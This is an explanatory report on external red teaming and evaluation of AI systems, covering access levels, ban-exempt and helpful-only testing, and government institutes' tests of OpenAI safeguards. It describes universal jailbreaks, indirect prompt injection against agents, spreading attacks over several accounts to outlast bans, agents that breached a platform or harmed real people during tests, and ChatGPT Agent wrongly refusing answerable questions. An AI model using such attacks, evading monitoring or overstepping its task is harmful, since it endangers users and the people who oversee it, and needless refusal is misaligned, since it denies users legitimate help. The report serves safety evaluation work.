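# Open external testing of AI systems and how it works with a developer's internal review

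## What external testing and internal review are

External testing of an AI system is testing by people who do not work for its developer. These testers may be hobbyists, academics, security researchers, government institutes or specialist firms, and some test without being invited. Developers also check their own systems. They decide whether a new model is fit to release, screen the traffic between users and the model, suspend accounts that break the rules, and investigate when something goes wrong. Together these checks form the internal review loop, in which the developer notices a problem, judges it, changes the system and checks the change. External testing constantly interacts with this loop. For example, an outside tester who types a message into ChatGPT is also a user whose message OpenAI screens, and someone at OpenAI has to act on the tester's findings before any problem is fixed.

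### Models, systems and ways of testing them

A test result depends heavily on whether the tester examined an AI model or a whole AI system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the model as the trained algorithm that produces predictions or decisions, and the system as one or more models combined with the data inputs, software, hardware and interfaces around them. In a chatbot, the parts around the model include a system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before every conversation), tools such as web browsing, classifiers that sort messages into permitted and forbidden kinds, and user accounts. In DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, a language model sits between the user and the image model and is meant to refuse or rewrite requests that violate policy. A tester who fails to get a forbidden picture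 has therefore tested the two models together and learned little about what the image model could draw alone.

Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 both with and without its own protections, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. More than 20 Microsoft specialists first tested the model without the protections. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the search assistant Microsoft was building on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the protections in place. They started with a list of risks from the first tests and still found new ones. Microsoft doesn't say how many, but it reasonably concludes that many risks depend on the application, so both the model and the finished product need testing.

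A safeguard is any measure for preventing harmful use or behaviour. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model, as well as classifiers and account suspensions in the system around it. Developers also keep versions of a model that ordinary users never see. A checkpoint is a version saved at one point in development. A helpful-only model is trained to answer every request, so that testers can measure its capabilities without refusals interfering.

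Testing methods also differ. An evaluation measures a system on a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, so that the result can be compared with an earlier version's. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and repair its weaknesses. One often leads to the other. Red teamers working on the speech feature of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. As Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI then built an evaluation that detects when the output departs from the preset voices, which made it possible to track whether the failure still happened.

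Red teaming can be automated and large in scale. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for a chat version of another model, Gopher, and gathered roughly 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Even a collection that large can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter failures, because it comes from a search for them.

### The internal review loop

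A developer can take in a signal and act on it at four points.

A developer bases its decision to release a model on evaluation results, red-teaming findings and reports on what the model can do. OpenAI (2024) described its process at the time in a safety update for that year's AI Seoul Summit. A Safety Advisory Group from across the company reviewed the capability reports and made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and the board of directors oversaw the process. The company could not release a model that scored above "Medium" on its risk scale until new safeguards had brought the score back down. More can change at this stage than at any later point, since the developer can still retrain the model, add protections, narrow the release or postpone it. More than 70 external experts supplied evidence for the assessment of GPT-4o, but the leadership made the release decision.

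Once the product is live, moderation begins, which is the automated or human screening of what users send to a system and what it returns. Software makes most of the decisions, one message or reply at a time, within policies and thresholds that staff have set. The immediate effect of a decision is that the system blocks one answer or lets it through, and the model doesn't change. Policies can also change, though more slowly. OpenAI reported in 2024 that using GPT-4 to help write content policy and to make moderation decisions let it revise policies sooner after spotting gaps, and spared human moderators some of the abusive material.

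Enforcement is action against an account that breaks the rules, such as a warning, suspension or ban. Automated rules or human reviewers decide whether to act. They draw on a longer record than moderation does, because some violations do not show in a single exchange. For example, two hundred near-identical requests from one account for a polite email to an accountant may be preparation for fraud, though one such request is harmless. Testers who probe for dangerous output leave much the same record as users who want that output, so they can lose their accounts in the middle of a study. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action, account bans or both.

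After release, the developer also monitors use and reviews incidents. This stage draws on the most varied signals, including usage logs, complaints, press reports, messages from researchers and calls from other companies. Staff first triage incoming reports, sorting them by validity, severity and the team responsible, and pass serious cases to the leadership. The developer may then change any part of the system, whether by adjusting one classifier threshold or by withdrawing a model. Incidents can also start before a product reaches the public, or entirely within a company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and outside evaluators took part in the investigation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

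At each of these points, somebody has to judge whether what was observed is a problem. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of a system that allows a safety, security or similar policy to fail, so the answer depends on what the policies cover. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes what staff do after a red-teaming campaign. They ask whether an existing policy governs each example and whether the example violates it. Where no policy applies, they ask whether the company should write one or change the model's behaviour. The company then adds good examples to automated evaluations for future versions, to check whether a repair has lasted. Outsiders can verify little of this. OpenAI's 2024 update names the bodies involved but gives no case in which the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release, so it is hard to tell how much the group's advice affected decisions.

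### Four measures of openness

How open a test is depends on who may take part, what they can access, when in the system's life cycle they can access it, and what they may publish.

Some external testing is open to anyone with an internet connection, and some is limited to a few named people. In this report, a tester is anyone outside the developer who probes a system, invited or not. An evaluator is an organisation that assesses a system or a developer under an agreement with the developer.

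*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access to a model into three grades. Black-box access lets testers send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and can include fine-tuning, which is further training on data of the tester's choice. White-box access opens the model's full internal state. The paper treats information separately, since a developer may or may not tell evaluators about the model's training data, the settings of the deployed product, internal test results and safeguards. The grades are only a rough guide to how much a tester can learn, because access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box even though it can reveal far more about dangerous capabilities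 than the public product does.

Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to test. Testing an early version without safeguards can inform the model's later training, but the findings may be obsolete by the time the product ships. Only the released product has every protection running, including account enforcement, but by then the public is already using it. The length of a test also matters, because in a week or less an evaluator can run the tests it already has but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, whereas the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

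Evaluators can have extensive access to a developer's systems and still have limited rights to publish what they find. One contract that Reuters saw lets a developer bar its evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and that those in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish.

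None of these measures captures the quality of the work, and a very open test can still be badly done. Anthropic's list of what an evaluator needs, as summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), includes expertise and independence from the company under assessment as well as sufficient access and freedom to publish.

The table shows where the main forms of external testing fall on the four scales. The entries describe the usual case, and individual programmes differ from it.

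| Form | Who may test | What they can reach | When | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public preview (early release to users) | Anyone with an account, or people on a waiting list | The product, with moderation running | Shortly before general release | Whatever the terms of use allow |
| Competition | Anyone who enters, sometimes after selection | Chosen models, often through the organiser's interface | On fixed dates, before or after release | Depends on the rules of the event |
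| Bounty (payment for each valid flaw) | Anyone, or an invited list | The product, or one safeguard | Mostly after release | Often only with the developer's consent |
| Uninvited research | Anyone | The public product | After release | Anything, at the researcher's own legal risk |
| Contracted evaluation | An evaluator that the developer has chosen | Pre-release versions and some non-public information | Often in the days or weeks before release | Whatever the contract allows |
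| Embedded evaluation | A few staff of a chosen evaluator | Internal models, records and employees | During training and internal use, and later | Their findings, subject to redaction |
| Released weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Anyone with suitable hardware | The whole model, without the developer's surrounding system | After release | Whatever the licence allows |

External testing seldom combines wide participation with deep access. Charnock and colleagues give two reasons why developers limit deep access. The first is security. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its classifiers learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked, and detailed outputs can reveal the model's size and architecture to a competitor. The second is staff time, because employees have to set up and supervise the access. The security risk and the workload both grow with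 every person let in. Charnock and colleagues think developers could limit both with measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site work and a dedicated liaison. This is plausible, though it rests mostly on analogy with those industries and not on trials at AI companies.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can examine the model to any depth and for as long as they like. But this examination comes after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies. It also covers only the model, so it cannot show how well the company moderates its own service or how quickly it suspends abusive accounts.

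### Where a test stands in relation to the loop

Two tests with identical terms can have very different effects, depending on whether the result reaches anyone who can act on it, and when.

A test is outside the loop when the developer learns the result only on publication, when everyone else does. Much uninvited research works this way. The researcher doesn't report to anyone at the company and can choose any question, but people who would misuse a flaw can read about it as soon as the staff who need to fix it.

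External testing runs alongside internal review when testers report to the developer, which then decides what to do with their findings. Bounties work this way, as do some reviews by evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a survey on use of the model had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. The review appeared in May, too late to change the February report, but it could put pressure on Anthropic to argue better next time.

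When external testers work inside the developer's review loop, their findings can inform a decision that the developer has yet to make. Red teamers working on OpenAI's DALL·E image generators found a gap in the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system. Testing at this stage is the most direct way for a finding to make a product safer. However, the developer also controls who tests and what they see, and experts whom Reuters consulted in October 2026 raised that concern about the independence of evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

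An external tester's influence on a company's decision depends on when their findings arrive and whether the company takes them seriously, as well as on how much access they have. An evaluator may see internal models and training records but deliver its report after the decision has been made. An uninvited researcher with only a public account can still bring about a change if the company takes their findings seriously before a launch.

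### From invited experts to embedded evaluators

OpenAI had outside experts test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it began recruiting testers for GPT-4 that August and eventually engaged 41 researchers and professionals in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI used technical changes, policy and enforcement to reduce many of the risks they identified, and acknowledged that some remained. It summarised the results in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks, and did not claim the exercise was comprehensive. One participant, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had not yet tested the final version or done its own fine-tuning.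 *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats the caveat that a reliable judgement of the launched model's risky capabilities would need both.

Participation in external testing widened sharply in 2023, when the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON held what its announcement, cited in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), called the "largest-ever public Generative AI Red Team". Developers separately began to give selected outside evaluators deeper access. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before and after release. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That autumn, developers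 announced embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a METR team on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, and safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of what was promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the terms did not amount to employee-level access.

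## How internal moderation changes what an outside test measures

Outside testers face the same moderation and enforcement as other users, so their tests partly measure how the developer treats them. A developer can agree to exempt testers from bans or to give them a version of the model without safeguards. These arrangements suit different questions, and a figure obtained under one can be badly wrong when used to answer a question suited to another.

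### Three test conditions

In a *full-protection test*, every safeguard runs and the tester risks a ban. The aim is to learn what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Uninvited researchers work under these conditions unless a safe harbour protects their accounts.

A test with all protections on is the closest to real use, but a ban can end the study before the tester has learned much. Enforcement can also change the system partway through. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company may review accounts that cross set thresholds for cyber risk, then monitor them more closely, move them to stricter blocking, or suspend or ban them. A tester who doesn't notice a move to stricter blocking will spend the rest of the study testing a product that most people don't use. Law-abiding testers also can't copy everything a criminal might do to get a replacement account.

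A *ban-exempt test* measures how strong the safeguards are by letting them block requests as usual while the developer does not ban the tester's account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason for the exemption: red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and their results vary more. Several of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

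In a *capability test*, the tester works without the safeguards, often on a helpful-only model, to find out what the model can do. Such tests can still miss capabilities even when the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes their results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. Testing without safeguards can also be dangerous. During one cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents, including a model with its cyber classifiers disabled, had acted against real people and organisations.

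AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds of safeguard, which help describe what a test leaves out. System safeguards stop people who can use a system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other protections effective over time. A ban-exempt test suspends an access safeguard, and a capability test removes system safeguards as well. A test that lasts a few days can reveal little about maintenance safeguards such as regular repairs. AISI recommends that developers state their assumptions and which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop. It would help if testers also listed the safeguards that were running, because without that list a reader can't tell what the result measures.

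### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants one forbidden answer from a chatbot. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and, independently, triggers a ban with probability *q*. The attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or triggers a ban.

An attempt brings neither a success nor a ban with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the attacker is then in the same position as before. The sequence ends at the first attempt that brings a success, a ban or both. Any given attempt does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which equals *p* + *q* − *pq*. The chance that this final attempt includes a success is

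*p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

An attempt that succeeds and triggers a ban at the same moment counts as a success, because the attacker already has the answer.

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, the formula gives a chance of success of 0.01/0.0595, or about 17% per account. A tester who is exempt from bans and makes 300 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker with ten independent accounts succeeds on at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.832¹⁰, or about 84%.

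| Who tries | Test condition | When they stop | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with one account | Full protection | At a success or a ban | 17% |
| Attacker with ten accounts | Full protection | At a success or the tenth ban | 84% |
| Tester exempt from bans | Ban-exempt | After 300 attempts | 95% |
| Tester with a helpful-only model | Capability | After one attempt | Close to 100%, if the model is capable of the answer |

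All four rows describe the same chatbot. Taking the exempt tester's 95% as the chance that a person with one account gets through would overstate that chance more than fivefold. A tester with one ordinary account has an 83% chance of being banned with nothing to report. The developer might also mistake that empty report for a sign of strong safeguards, even though an attacker with ten accounts would probably get through. The helpful-only result gives no information about *p* or *q*.

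Some of the example's assumptions matter much more than others. It assumes that success and a ban are independent within a single attempt, but this has little effect on the result. One account's chance of success would be 16.7% if successful attempts never triggered a ban and 20% if they always did.

A constant *p* is much less realistic, because attackers learn. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes tests of hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent that is working for someone else. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks far better than its predecessor had, but the success rate rose sharply when NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried new attacks developed for the upgraded model. Attackers can also share what they find. If someone shares an attack that works half the time, *p* becomes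 0.5, and a single account succeeds before a ban about 95% of the time, even with *q* unchanged. Bans therefore protect much more against people who are still searching for an attack than against people who already have one.

A constant ban risk *q* is also doubtful, because enforcement usually depends on an account's accumulated record. If the developer never bans an account during its first 20 attempts and the risk is 5% per attempt after that, the chance that one account succeeds before being banned rises from 17% to about 32%.

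The figure for ten accounts assumes that the developer can't connect them. If identity checks catch the attacker returning after the first ban, the 84% falls back to 17%. Learning across accounts raises the figure, because the attacker can start the tenth account with everything learned on the other nine.

An attacker may need more than one success. If a project requires three separate answers, each equally hard to get, an attacker using a single account has about a 0.4% chance of getting all three before being banned. The exempt tester has about a 58% chance of getting three or more in 300 attempts. The gap between attacker and tester is widest for harmful projects that need a lot of help, but it shrinks if the attacker's first success yields a method that works on every later request.

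### Misreading published results

Refusals can lower a score that is supposed to measure something else. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, on a benchmark of social bias. On questions that contained enough information for an answer, it scored below OpenAI's o3 model, mainly because it wrongly declined to answer, which the grading counts as an error. The same effect would be more serious in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a low score from a model that keeps refusing can look like evidence that the model is harmless.

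Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI two versions for its cyber tests, one representative of the launch model and one that refused less often. CAISI's experts worked with the first version and switched to the second when the first refused.

AISI received the same two kinds of version and ran them on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack once in ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that its capability results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can reach, so this result doesn't show that a member of the public could get the same help from ChatGPT. It also doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company, because the simulation had no active defenders.

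Many figures in system cards come from tests that fall between a ban-exempt test and a capability test. The model keeps its trained refusals but runs without the surrounding moderation. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies in ordinary conversations might violate its harassment policy. It did this by having GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to past conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI expects the rate in the real product to be lower, because other safeguards catch some of these replies, and it calls the method experimental.

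When OpenAI tested whether hostile web content could make ChatGPT Agent fetch and leak private data, the model resisted in 67% of cases. According to OpenAI's system card, this figure covers only the model's behaviour. Automated monitors and confirmation requests also protect users, so the attacks that the model failed to resist would not necessarily succeed against them. Only a test of the whole product could show whether these protections would stop those attacks.

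### Counting bans as lost time

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper by Clymer and colleagues, notes that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. The paper proposes testing bans separately and then combining the results.

In the main evaluation, red teamers work through a list of harmful requests and try to get useful answers from the safeguarded system. When the developer would normally ban a red teamer, it instead tells them and adds a time penalty to their score, so they still have a reason to avoid detection. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get past identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust this figure to account for illegal methods that the team can't try. The evaluation produces a curve for each red teamer that plots the number of requests they fulfilled against the time they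 spent, including penalties.

Clymer and colleagues use the curves to estimate risk. Suppose an attacker with a helpful-only model can make *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days. The attacker then needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the chance of success that *r*/*Q* days would have brought without safeguards:

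*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

To take invented numbers again, 40 requests at two a day take 20 days. If safeguards and bans cost the attacker another 60 days, it takes 80 days to get equally far. How much harm this prevents depends on how many attackers would give up sooner. The model therefore includes *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend, and calculates expected harm as

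*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* the expected damage from each successful one. Subtracting the harm that would occur if the AI system did not exist leaves the harm that the system adds.

This calculation uses results from each test condition where they apply, so no one has to treat a ban-exempt tester as an ordinary attacker. Capability tests inform *p*_pre and *Q*. The ban-exempt evaluation supplies most of *E*(*r*), and the separate test of bans supplies the rest.

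Repairs need a similar adjustment. In the paper's example, the developer repairs newly discovered weaknesses every 24 hours. A red teamer who found a reusable attack could finish the list of requests before the next repair, whereas a real attacker might need only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer make repairs during the evaluation after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

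The procedure is a proposal for a hypothetical developer, and the paper contains no measurements from a real one. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model's attackers are novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so the result wouldn't apply to a well-funded group. The method also works poorly for harms that take only a few requests, because an attacker could finish before any ban or repair took effect. Its most useful idea is to record when the developer would have banned the tester, which any ban-exempt test could do.

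### AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The details come from OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could probe parts of the system separately, and disabled the enforcement that would have banned AISI's accounts.

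AISI's team looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards whatever the request. AISI would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would test again. The two teams met roughly once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI in response to its results.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes to the product, to others with changes in how its systems enforced its policies, and to others with further training of its classifiers. It also measured and improved its monitoring using the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against it. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed configuration faults that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. A test of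 the classifier alone could easily have missed these faults, since a classifier can't flag material that never reaches it.

OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would have neither AISI's inside information nor its exemption from bans. With both, AISI could find weaknesses more efficiently, including some an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. The number of reports is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers would have succeeded.

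OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. OpenAI also says that, near the end of the work, developing a universal attack on the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. It infers that its monitoring would probably flag anyone who tried the same thing, and that a ban would eventually follow.

This is a reasonable inference, but it goes beyond what AISI tested. The bans were off, so nobody observed one. OpenAI doesn't publish how many flags there were or how many it takes to ban an account, and estimating how far an attacker could get would require both numbers. An attacker could also spread the flags over several accounts. The flags arose while AISI was developing its attacks, and someone who obtained a finished attack would skip most of that stage.

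AISI's short notice, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. It is dated 13 September 2025, the day after OpenAI's post, and AISI's blog lists no fuller account of the work through late October 2026. The notice supports OpenAI's description of the access, but OpenAI is the only source for the number of reports, the fixes and the assessment of the flags. Anthropic's similar post about its own safeguards, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes continuing access for both institutes at various stages of model development.

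### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on attacks against users of ChatGPT Agent, rather than misuse by them. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the system was built, and CAISI later tested the released product. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and to impersonate the user on websites they were logged into.

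CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the two vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. Further work showed that this was wrong, and CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about 50% of the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. If CAISI had assessed the vulnerabilities only on their own, it might have dismissed them both.

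The 50% figure is the success rate of a finished attack, developed by specialists who had seen the system before its release. It doesn't mean that half of all attackers would have succeeded, or that half of CAISI's attempts did while it was searching for the attack. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, so the uncertainty around the figure is unknown.

Bans would have been a weak defence in this case because the account in the session belongs to the victim. OpenAI could ban the attacker only if the attacker had also used an account, for instance to prepare the attack. Whether CAISI was exempt from bans therefore matters much less here than in AISI's work on biological misuse.

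The US government's published account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is also brief. It confirms that CAISI identified security issues and that improvements followed, but it refers readers to the companies' posts and contains no figures.

### AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model works as an agent. Developing the jailbreak took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

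OpenAI doesn't say whether it had suspended bans for this test or how many flags AISI's work triggered. The six hours are therefore best read as how long the safeguards held against experts. An ordinary attacker would probably need longer, being less skilled and perhaps facing bans, but we can't calculate how much longer from this result. The comparison with 2025 also doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards had weakened, because the earlier work concerned biology and OpenAI published no comparable time for it.

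Other external red teamers tested the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from their campaigns. This shows that the repairs worked against attacks OpenAI already knew about. They may not stop new ones, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also held up well until CAISI designed attacks specifically for it.

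## Public previews, competitions and red-teaming events

AISI and CAISI tested OpenAI's safeguards with a few specialists who had inside information. A public test instead relies on hundreds or thousands of people who try to make a system fail, or simply use it and rate its answers. Most of them know no more about the system than any other user. These events produce impressive counts of attempts and successes, but the counts depend heavily on the organisers' rules.

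### How a public test runs

Organisers recruit testers openly or by invitation. In 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with NIST that was open to any US resident aged 18 or over (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Singapore's challenge that year drew some participants from institutions. The six from Japan came from universities, a research institute, the Japan AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Neither method produces a representative sample of a product's users, because open entry attracts people with time and interest and invitations bring in the organisers' contacts.

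The organisers also write the tasks. In spring 2025 the company Gray Swan held a competition on AI agents with 44 simulated scenarios, each with an agent, its tools, a harmful goal and criteria for success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, gives the example of a medical assistant that must not reveal one patient's records to another. Because the scenarios are simulated, no real patients are put at risk. But testers look mainly for failures that earn points, so an event can miss a serious problem that the organisers didn't make into a task.

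Testers usually reach the models through the organiser's website rather than the developer's product, and the organiser may change the settings. Gray Swan's next competition tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, to be fair to models without that feature. The results, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), may therefore not apply to the settings customers use.

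Time limits favour quick methods over slow ones. The date a model joins can also affect its results. OpenAI's o3 entered the spring 2025 competition late, after players had spent weeks practising on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

A competition's rules can raise or lower the number of successful attacks it counts. In most scenarios of the prompt-injection competition, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. But attackers could also read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to bring about, which real attackers seldom would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attempt. That is fair given how much the attackers knew, but the count also leaves out harm that the user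 could see.

Judges then have to apply the rule thousands of times. Gray Swan used a program to check the agent's actions and a language model to score its reply from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7. The organisers chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. In the spring 2025 event, players could appeal against automated verdicts to human experts at AISI. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because players have no reason to contest a success that the judge wrongly accepted.

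Prizes influence where people spend their effort. The $171,800 pool in spring 2025 rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. Rewarding totals encourages participants to repeat what works on weak models, whereas rewarding first breaks encourages them to attack strong ones. In the later competition, each participant saw the 13 models under random aliases, which reduced another bias by making it harder to single out one company.

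After the event, the organisers decide who gets the data. Published attacks let other researchers check the results, but attackers can use them too. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but not on any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and AISI and CAISI received everything. Outsiders can therefore rerun the scenarios but can't recheck most of the verdicts.

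### DEF CON 31

The AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas in August 2023. Their press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants, an average of about 74 messages each. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Scale AI built the platform. Participants chose from separate challenges on information integrity, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

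The numbers of people and messages measure turnout, and a visitor's greeting counts as a message just as a serious attack does. Measuring how often a model failed would instead require the number of submissions the judges accepted and the number of attempts at each challenge.

Alan Mislove, then an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote later that month that the organisers would give the companies the data to improve their models. The organisers also planned a full report and hoped to open the data to approved researchers. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, adds that Mislove's office and the Congressional AI Caucus received information from the event. Mislove does not mention any fixes by developers, but the analysis was still under way when he wrote. He also does not say that the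 companies had to report later what they had changed. The exercise therefore had no public step at which a developer had to accept or reject a finding.

### NIST's ARIA pilot and other public exercises

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines red teaming with model testing, which checks claimed capabilities, and field testing, in which people use an application as they normally would (*ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024). NIST added field testing to learn what content people encounter in regular use and whom it helps or harms, which red teaming can't show.

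The pilot used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore a user's dietary needs and a travel adviser confidently state falsehoods. Because leaking a plot twist is harmless, NIST could let the general public take part. However, developers probably work much harder to protect dangerous information than plot twists, so failing to protect one may be weak evidence of failing to protect the other.

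Humane Intelligence ran the public red teaming online in September and October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled and that the exercise targeted three language models. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports seven applications from five organisations in the whole pilot.

In the pilot report, NIST (2025) says an application violates its rules if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. A system therefore can't pass by refusing everything. NIST also asked the red teamers whether violations were obvious and whether they had caused harmful results outside the assigned scenario, which helps find failures that the tasks didn't cover.

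Even trained annotators found it difficult to decide what counted as a violation. Across 508 dialogues from the three kinds of test, they recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, so violations made up 29% of their definite answers. In another 111 judgements they couldn't tell, and in 223 they gave no verdict because of their answer to an earlier question. A separate set of calibrated judgements contains 49 violations and 218 non-violations, which puts violations at 18%. Neither percentage is a dependable failure rate, and because the two sets may cover different dialogues, the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of calibration.

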